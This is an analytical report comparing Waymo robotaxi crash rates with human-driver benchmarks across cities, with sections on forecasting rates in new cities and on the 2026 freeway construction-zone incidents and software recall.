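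Waymo's cars had driven 49.96 million miles without a driver in that time, so 64 crashes gave a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human benchmark came from police records for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. About 900,000 vehicles had crashed in 222 billion miles, a rate of 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

Nearly all the uncertainty in that interval comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. Waymo's own method for such intervals makes this plain. If Waymo's crash rate is *R* times the human rate, and the two groups drive *M*₁ and *M*₂ miles, then each crash in the combined total has the probability

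*R* × *M*₁ / (*R* × *M*₁ + *M*₂)

of being one of Waymo's. The interval contains the values of *R* that fit the observed split reasonably well. On IIHS's figures, equal rates would have given Waymo about 203 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging which crashes people would report is the weakest step. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the filings, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the 577 they had dismissed. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But these percentages work out to about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, including about 92 they had dismissed, which is more than the 159 they kept.

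Officers can attend a crash without filing a report, so 180 isn't necessarily the better count. Raising Waymo's total in proportion would lower the reduction to about 64%. The difference would disappear entirely only if 139 of the 308 excluded driverless Waymo crashes should have been counted.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) made the same judgement using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which applied written criteria for police reporting. On a similar set of crashes, the model put 26.8% in the reportable or doubtful groups, fairly close to IIHS's 21.6%. However, edits that should have made no difference changed the model's answer about 18% of the time, so it was less consistent than this agreement suggests.

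### Counting vehicles, streets and unreported crashes

When comparing human drivers with robotaxis, researchers have to count the human drivers' crashed vehicles, not their crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' crashes and miles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower number would make a fleet of exactly average safety look about 75% worse than human drivers.

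Waymo also weights the human benchmark on its safety website by where its cars drive. Crash rates vary greatly within a city, and Waymo's cars spend much of their time in busy districts.

This effect is easiest to see in the San Francisco area, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.28. Waymo's figure includes a correction for unreported crashes, but it would still be about 4.6 without it. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself during the study. Waymo's weighting is better suited to judging its cars, but it also makes the benchmark much easier to beat.

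The second adjustment is for injury crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without this step, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate from several sources, and there is evidence that underreporting varies by location. Waymo doesn't correct the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the published reductions are slightly too small.

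### Waymo's pooled results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven enough miles in five metropolitan areas to publish the following comparison. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals do not include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
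| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles. This makes the Waymo and human figures comparable, but the rule would exclude a collision like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where an SUV hit a pickup truck while trying to get around a stopped Waymo.

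The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues introduced this breakdown in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The same pattern appears in the June 2026 figures for injury crashes:

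| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

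Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided. About half of the injury crashes it still has are rear-end crashes, and IIHS data suggest that other drivers cause most of these by running into the Waymo. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, although that figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than they did into human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

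### Why 68% and 82% do not conflict

IIHS's 68% reduction covers all crashes that a person would probably report, including those that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% reduction covers crashes with a reported injury. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's.

The rates behind those two percentages are quite different:

| | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
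|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo defines injury crashes more broadly than IIHS does. It includes any injury alleged in the federal reports, while IIHS first removed crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't report. Waymo also raised the human benchmark to account for busy streets and unreported crashes. Its injury-crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are therefore both about two and a half times IIHS's, and the ratio between them barely changes. IIHS's injury result is less certain because it is based on 14 crashes, with seven more in which nobody recorded how badly people were hurt. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction relative to human drivers would be about 72%.

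### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles with claims against privately owned cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how insurers might price robotaxi risk, reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

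Waymo runs modern cars while many people drive old ones, so the study also compared Waymo with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Those figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 15 to 20% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general, so their safety features can explain only a little of Waymo's advantage.

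Liability claims are a narrower measure than crashes because people make them against the party they hold responsible. A fleet that other drivers often hit from behind can therefore have many crashes and few claims. The human mileage is also an estimate. Chen and Shladover criticized an earlier Swiss Re study for relying on estimates of insured drivers' annual mileage, and for combining San Francisco and Phoenix, which are very different places to drive.

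### The mix of crashes, and empty cars

Every comparison so far requires the fleet's mileage. Jang didn't need mileage to study whether the crashes that happen are the same sort that human drivers have, and so could include every company that files federal reports. The November 2026 version covers 2,450 incidents, of which 828 occurred from 2021 to 2024 and can be compared with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

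Two differences appeared under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the language model that sorted the crashes tended to put too many in that group. The federal data provide no direct way to check how well the model recognized turns across another vehicle's path.

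A crash type can make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes without happening at a lower rate, because an unusually large number of rear-end crashes reduces the share of every other type. Waymo's mileage makes it possible to calculate rates for one company, and its rates of intersection and single-vehicle crashes are much lower than those of human drivers.

Jang also found that the federal data can mislead researchers. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for only "none" in the 2021 to 2024 crashes returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. Tows can mislead too, because companies tow automated cars that can't resume driving even if the damage is slight. As a result, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was towed. If researchers treat any tow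 as a sign of severity, driverless cars appear to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

The more important complication is that a driverless car may have nobody inside to hurt. Jang compared the share of reportable crashes that injured anyone:

| Vehicles | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| All driverless cars | 28% |
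| Driverless cars with nobody inside | 14% |
| Driverless cars with passengers | 44% |
| Human-driven vehicles | 66% |

The gap between all driverless cars and human-driven vehicles is 37.5 percentage points. It shrinks to 21.8 points when only occupied driverless cars are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The sample has only 80 occupied cars, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in route and timing.

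This 42% applies to how severe crashes are once they happen, not to how much of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from empty cars. IIHS's data allow a rough estimate of how empty cars affect the rate. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, 31 involved an empty car. If those had been as likely to hurt someone as the other 33, Waymo would have had about 29 crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome instead of 21, and its rate of such crashes would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

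Waymo also cites airbag deployments as evidence, since its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that empty cars have one real benefit, which is that they expose fewer people to harm. That benefit would shrink or disappear if robotaxis added enough traffic.

### Choosing the human drivers

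The usual benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a fleet could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover in each city. It does use a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in its simulations. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare fleets with either all drivers or attentive ones, but warn that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe".

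Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, instead compared robotaxis with ride-hail drivers, who do the same job on the same streets. Waymo says that no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of crash types, but Uber's 2020 filings with the CPUC allow a limited one in San Francisco.

Chen and Shladover found 15.5 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Uber's drivers and 14.1 for Waymo's driverless cars. These rates are too close to show which group crashes less often. Waymo's 95% interval runs from about 8 to 24, and Uber's drivers probably reported a smaller share of their minor collisions than Waymo did.

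Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison. In the same filings, people alleged an injury in 518 of Uber's 2,158 crashes, a rate of 3.7 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's current rate in the Bay Area is 0.67, about 82% lower. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and slightly different areas. It may also overstate Uber's rate, because Uber's mileage was totaled from passenger trips and may omit the driving between them.

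The benchmarks also don't match the cars' driving hours. Waymo estimates that the share of its miles driven overnight is about four times the average person's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so an all-day benchmark may understate how often people would crash if they drove the same hours as Waymo. Chen and Shladover, writing about the early services, thought night driving gave the cars an advantage because the streets were emptier. Both effects are plausible, but the human mileage data give only annual averages, not mileage by time of day.

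Differences in speed limits probably favour Waymo in these comparisons, because crashes on slower roads tend to do less harm. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although police records gave no limit for about a quarter of the human crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for this difference because they didn't know how many miles each group drove at each speed limit.

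IIHS and Waymo limit their comparisons to surface streets, so none of the reductions applies to the freeway driving that California stopped in November 2026. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate result.

### Company data and outside checks

Waymo's employees wrote or co-wrote most of the studies with the largest samples. The company responds that journals reviewed its methods, that anyone can download the data behind its results, and that federal law requires it to report the crashes. That requirement does not cover mileage, but Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would match the human rate only if the company had driven less than a third of the miles it claimed.

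Waymo's choice of which results to display deserves more suspicion. In June 2025, Waymo removed police-reported crashes from the main page of its safety website but kept them in a downloadable file. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries. Three months later, it announced that it would stop comparing all crashes with any property damage, because the amended federal order covered only some minor crashes.

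Both reasons are sound. But an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found a reduction of only 55% in police-reported crashes, compared with 80% in injury crashes, so the page now shows the outcomes on which Waymo does best. IIHS's 68% figure is valuable partly because it restores the broader comparison.

The study by IIHS, a separate organization, isn't wholly independent of the companies. It used Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such studies. More importantly, the companies write the crash descriptions that outsiders have to interpret. Jang looked at 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model identified seven of these from the companies' descriptions alone. Human readers may do better, but they work from the same descriptions.

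Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact to study rear-end crashes. Among the more severe ones, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal. This supports IIHS's finding about who hits whom without relying on the companies' wording.

### Operators without usable mileage

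Teoh and colleagues identified 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but lacked the mileage data to calculate a crash rate. They want companies to report mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether a person was supervising. New state rules will provide some of this data, but only for California.

Without mileage data, even the share of crashes that are severe can mislead. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had more reportable crashes per mile, or it may have had fewer minor ones.

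The raw number of crash reports Tesla has filed for its Austin robotaxis can't be compared directly with Waymo's from earlier years. Tesla's service opened in June 2025, after the IIHS data end and just as the federal order stopped covering many minor crashes. Tesla also began with employees in the cars, so a crash rate from those miles reflects both the system and its monitor. The weekly mileage figures that Tesla now publishes can be used to calculate a crash rate only if they separate monitored miles from unmonitored ones and cover the same dates and places as the crashes.

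Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would need about 920,000 unmonitored miles without an injury crash to bring the upper limit on its injury crash rate below that benchmark. To show that its rate was no higher than Waymo's 0.52, Tesla would need about 5.8 million such miles. Both figures assume that the two companies drive on similar streets, and both would rise if Tesla had an injury crash.

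### What the average can forecast

Waymo's early injury crash results, measured against human drivers, would have been a very close forecast of its later ones. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. It reported 82% fewer at about 170 million miles and again at 271.3 million. The company changed its methods along the way, and each total includes the miles before it, but more than 97% of the miles in the latest total came after the first result.

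The forecast worked because it was about an average, and most of the new driving was much like the old. An average like this changes slowly when a new kind of failure appears. If a new fault in Waymo's cars had caused ten extra injury crashes over those 271.3 million miles, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

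## Whether a record in one city predicts crash rates in the next

Waymo says its results so far build confidence that its approval process will produce similar results "as Waymo expands into new areas". Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was well below that of human drivers, but they warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later. Each launch since Phoenix has been an opportunity to test whether earlier results carry over to a new city.

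### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo enters a city in stages. People first drive its cars around the area to map it in detail. Test drivers then supervise while the cars drive themselves. Once the company judges the system ready, it removes the test driver and carries employees, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone who books a ride. The stages can overlap. In early 2023, 9to5Google reported that preview riders were taking driverless trips while employees tested the cars across a larger part of the same city.

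A city's first driverless year used to produce very little evidence. Teoh and colleagues list 70,000 rider-only miles in San Francisco in 2022, 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023 and 555,000 in Austin in 2024. Miles accumulated much faster in Atlanta. Carrier Management (2025) included it among Waymo's cities in July 2025, and the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles there by the end of June 2026.

Waymo chooses the city, the neighbourhoods and the starting date, and says it scales "incrementally and deliberately" (Waymo, 2024). If the cars do badly under supervision, the company can delay the launch, and the city will have no rider-only crash rate until then. Each launch is therefore an easier test than sending the fleet to a city picked at random. This selection matters little when forecasting Waymo's next launch, since the company will presumably choose that city in the same way. It matters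 more if Waymo started with the easiest cities, or if competition pushes it to open new ones sooner.

### The launches up to 2024

The IIHS study gives separate results for Waymo's first four cities, again for police-reportable crashes of any severity. The intervals below are calculated from its counts and leave out the small uncertainty in the human rates.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
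|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin is based on only two crashes, so it is weak evidence that the company's record failed to carry over there. With one crash, the rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher. At Waymo's Phoenix crash rate, the expected number of crashes over the same distance was 0.6, and two or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. The Austin data could rule out a very high crash rate, such as five times the human rate, but could not show whether the cars were as safe there as in Phoenix or only as safe as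 local drivers.

The same half-million miles also included no injury crashes, so a measure based only on injuries would have shown a perfect record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo was testing in Austin at the time and had not fully opened the service to the public.

By June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with the 68 predicted by the human benchmark. Airbags had deployed in five crashes, compared with a predicted 49. These outcomes are narrower than IIHS's, so they don't directly update its 4% figure, but they are strong evidence that Waymo drives better than people in Austin.

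IIHS's yearly counts provide enough data to reconstruct forecasts for the earlier launches using only what was known at the time. At the end of 2022, Waymo had one reportable crash in 782,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. That rate would have predicted 20 crashes in San Francisco over the next two years, and there were 25. The match was mostly luck, because a single crash in Phoenix was compatible with anything from about 1 to 114 crashes in San Francisco.

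The forecast for Los Angeles was based on more data. By the end of 2023, Phoenix and San Francisco together had 17 crashes in 9.8 million miles. At that rate, Los Angeles would have had about nine crashes in 2024, but it had six. Chance could explain the difference, but the cars may also have been improving, since crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco both fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2024.

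### Rates and percentages in five cities

Waymo's figures through June 2026 allow a better comparison. The crash counts and intervals are calculated from its published rates and miles.

| City | Miles | Injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 52 | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.74) | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 55 | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.87) | 6.71 | 90% |
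| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 58 | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.12) | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 11 | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 7 | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest benchmark is about 3.4 times the lowest. If the fleet had the same underlying rate in all five cities, chance would produce differences as large as Waymo's about 19% of the time. The gap between Los Angeles and Phoenix, taken alone, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the most striking of ten possible pairs.

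The percentage reduction in a new city depends heavily on the benchmark. San Francisco's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 90% below that city's benchmark, but the same rate would be only 66% below the benchmark in Phoenix.

Changing the benchmark can reverse the order of the cities. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. IIHS's percentages also put Phoenix first, with San Francisco well behind, but Waymo's put San Francisco first and Phoenix fourth of five. The two sets cover different crashes and years, but much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmarks.

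IIHS's injury-crash rates for human drivers across whole urban areas range only from 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco to 1.73 in Los Angeles. Much of the spread in Waymo's benchmarks probably comes from the weighting it applies for the streets its cars use. Nobody knows those weights until the service is running, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how often Waymo would crash in a new city could not predict the percentage reduction it would announce.

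The benchmark also changes as a service grows. San Francisco's fell from 7.47 to 6.71 between the December 2025 and June 2026 releases, while Waymo's rate fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Between those releases, Waymo merged its Bay Area service zones and said it had expanded into "more complex environments including airport service" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). The lower benchmark suggests that people have fewer injury crashes, on average, on the added streets, which may also explain some of Waymo's improvement.

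### Forecasting Atlanta from Phoenix

A forecaster using the Phoenix record to predict Waymo's safety in another city can assume that Waymo will have the same injury crash rate per mile there, or that its rate will again be 71% below the local human benchmark. The two assumptions give very different predictions.

| City | Injury crashes predicted by Phoenix's rate | Predicted by Phoenix's percentage reduction | Actual |
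|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 46 | 160 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 38 | 48 | 58 |
| Austin | 12 | 20 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 4.8 | 16 | 7 |

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the first results from Atlanta, the newest of these cities, in June. At Phoenix's rate of 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, Atlanta's 8.624 million miles would have produced 4.8, but seven occurred. With a Poisson mean of 4.8, seven or more would occur about one time in five, so the excess is weak evidence that Atlanta is harder for the cars. Phoenix's percentage reduction predicted 16 crashes, and with that mean, seven or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time.

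The Phoenix rate in this calculation includes miles driven after the Atlanta service opened. A stricter forecast would use an older rate, but the result changes little, since the rate through December 2025 was 0.58, which predicts 5.0 crashes. A forecast from an even older record is less accurate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles across three cities through October 2023, which predicts 3.5 crashes. That rate came from only about three crashes, though, and was compatible with a true rate as high as 1.2 per million miles.

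Airbag deployments provide a second check that doesn't depend on whether anyone alleges an injury. Phoenix's rate predicted 25 crashes with airbag deployments in San Francisco (the actual number was 26), 20 in Los Angeles (19), 6.3 in Austin (5) and 2.6 in Atlanta (2).

Los Angeles had 20 more injury crashes than Phoenix's rate predicted, but no excess of airbag crashes. The extra injury crashes may have been mostly minor. People there may also be more likely to allege an injury after a light collision, and Waymo counts every alleged injury. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

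A forecast from one city to another has to be judged against how well a city's record predicts its own later crashes. Waymo's figures for its first four cities through December 2025, each applied to the same city's next six months, predicted 69 injury crashes in total. About 54 happened, assuming Waymo did not revise its earlier counts.

| City | Predicted from its own record, January to June 2026 | Actual |
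|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 14 | 12 |
| San Francisco | 22 | 14 |
| Los Angeles | 26 | 24 |
| Austin | 7 | 4 |

Forecasts from one half-year to the next in the same city were 28% too high overall. Phoenix's crash rate, applied to the other four cities, was 23% too low. The overall error was no larger between cities than between half-years, although errors for individual cities were larger in both cases.

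The Phoenix record predicts average injury-crash rates in Waymo's other four cities to within a factor of about 1.5, which is far more useful than having no record. Without it, someone who assumed that Waymo would crash as often as local drivers would have expected 56 injury crashes in Atlanta.

That result concerns only the average. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports the low injury rate but also cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and driving into floodwater, both of which can happen without a crash.

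### How an insurer would combine the cities

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has any record in a new city, and to adjust it as crashes come in. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats this as a problem in credibility theory, the branch of insurance mathematics that deals with small samples. Its author, Doyeon Jang, estimates a city's crash rate as

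*Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate of all the cities).

The credibility weight, *Z*, lies between 0 and 1 and equals *E*/(*E* + *K*), where *E* is the distance driven in the city. *K* is larger when crash counts are noisier and smaller when cities' underlying crash rates differ more. Jang's weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight.

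The data are 648 Waymo crashes of all severities reported under the federal order between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang estimated that the fleet drove 116 million miles in that time.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight | Blended rate | Rate using Waymo's published miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 | 6.8 |
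| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 | 5.9 |

Austin's own rate, for example, is the worst of the four, but it gets a weight of only 0.12, so the city's blended rate is close to the overall average of 5.59.

Austin's rate is also largely an artefact of how Jang divided the total miles among the cities. Jang used each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which gives too many to Phoenix and too few to the fastest-growing cities. The last column of the table instead uses the miles driven from July 2025 to March 2026, calculated from the June 2025 totals in EVMagz and the March 2026 totals from Waymo. This period is slightly shorter than the one the crashes cover, so these rates are a little too high, but they are better for comparing cities.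 Austin's rate drops from 10.15 to 5.9, and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest drops from 3.5 to 1.7.

The ratio of 1.7 between cities is about the same as for injury crashes, but the counts of reportable crashes are large enough to show that Phoenix has fewer per mile than the other three cities.

Jang then tested how well each model could predict crashes in a new city by leaving out one of the four cities at a time and fitting the model to the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual number of crashes in the omitted city, so scores closer to zero are better. A model with one rate for every city scored −133. Models with partial pooling, which let each city's rate differ from the average but assume that the rates are related, scored between −28 and −30.

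The model that lost to partial pooling combined all the cities into a single rate, although Jang calls it "no pooling". With no pooling, each city would rely on its own crashes, and a new city would have none. Most of the loss came from Phoenix. The other three cities' rate predicted about 345 crashes there, and because the model allowed for no variation beyond chance, it gave the actual count of 134 almost no probability. With Waymo's published miles, the same method would have predicted about 206. That is still well above 134, so a forecaster needs to allow for real differences between cities, but the mileage estimates exaggerate the single-rate model's failure.

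### Measuring how similar two cities are

Forecasts for a new city might improve if they gave more weight to the cities most like it. Jang trained a small neural network to measure this similarity from road layouts, population, land use and human crash records in 5,239 small areas across seven cities. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scored 0.87 with San Francisco, and Austin scored 0.91 with Phoenix.

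Using the learned similarity measure didn't improve the forecasts. The model that used it scored −30.2, while the one that treated all cities as equally related scored −28.2, a difference too small to mean much with four cities. Jang then ran simulations that assumed crash rates do follow the learned similarities. With about 40 crashes per city, a single test would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the learned measure over a simpler one based on the raw features. Because of that assumption, the simulations can be used to estimate how much evidence a fair test would need, but not its likely result.

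Jang also published forecasts for three cities, in reportable crashes per million miles:

| City | Most similar Waymo city | Median forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

The intervals accurately reflect how little can be inferred from four cities, but the medians are implausibly low. Boston's forecast draws mainly on San Francisco, where the observed rate was about 7, yet its median is 1.18. All three medians are well below the lowest rate in any of the four cities.

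The probable cause is that the published formula for a new city leaves out the model's effect for each software version. The version that accounts for about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by roughly six. Restoring this effect would raise the medians to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, all within the range of existing cities.

The mistake would matter to an insurer. Jang shows how the forecasts would change if there were zero, one or three crashes in the first million miles, and treats three as a bad result. At Waymo's average rate in the existing cities, there would be five or six.

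### Newer cities and other companies

Waymo's newer cities could provide the next tests, but the company has published crash rates for only five of the cities it serves. Jang found Waymo crashes in the federal file for Miami, Dallas, Houston, Washington, Orlando, San Antonio, Nashville and Philadelphia. Without mileage for those cities, researchers can't calculate crash rates to compare with a forecast.

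Waymo's rule for adding a city to its published results can also affect how well they predict crash rates elsewhere. Detailed results for Austin first appeared with data through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo left Atlanta out of the next release because, with limited mileage, its results were "not yet statistically significant". If significance were the rule, a city where Waymo crashed as often as human drivers might never appear, and the published cities would all be successes. Requiring a fixed number of miles would avoid this problem. Waymo says it shows cities with "sufficient" miles but doesn't give a number.

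Future launches may be harder to interpret because the car is changing too. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed with the CPUC in January, covers both a larger California territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai. If crash rates change in the new territory, outsiders will need the miles driven by each vehicle model to tell whether the roads or the car caused the change.

The evidence that average crash rates carry over from city to city comes entirely from Waymo, because no other company offers a usable comparison. Cruise expanded to other cities before it closed, and Teoh and colleagues attribute 32 reportable driverless crashes to it in San Francisco, five in Austin and one in Phoenix. Without mileage, the higher count in Austin than in Phoenix could mean that Cruise's cars crashed at a higher rate there or that they drove more. Zoox's record also lacks mileage. Baidu's main fleets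 are in China, outside the federal reporting order.

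## New road types and weather: freeways, floods and snow

Waymo's crash rates were similar from one city to the next, but the comparison covered only surface streets in places without much snow. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

### Freeway rides and the first closures

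A Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto that the company's cars had driven on California highways for years before the public could ride on them. To prepare, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo generated synthetic scenarios that varied the car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surrounding conditions, and worked out protocols with the California Highway Patrol. The CPUC approved freeway driving in March 2024. The DMV approved a larger operating domain for the driverless service on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo eventually offered freeway rides in five markets, which Potter lists in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

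*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives the best account of what went wrong that spring. On 11 April, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could have known about them before any car set out. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

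On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area left the lane next to a closed one and drove between the cones into the construction zone. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

SFist (2026) reproduced a post in which a passenger, Elliot Slade, described a ride in the Bay Area that week. Slade wrote that the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. "Genuinely thought we were about to die," Slade wrote. Waymo's filing doesn't mention individual passengers, but the story fits the defect described there, in which a car may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed.

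Waymo stopped its freeway service after its internal safety committee met on 19 May. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* that customers who opened the app that Thursday found no freeway routes.

### The June recall and the return to service

Waymo decided on 8 June to file a software recall covering all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Some earlier recalls followed low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles.

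In its first filing, which reached NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but gave few details. According to the more detailed version of 2 July, the new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo made it easier for remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered a closure, and changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures.

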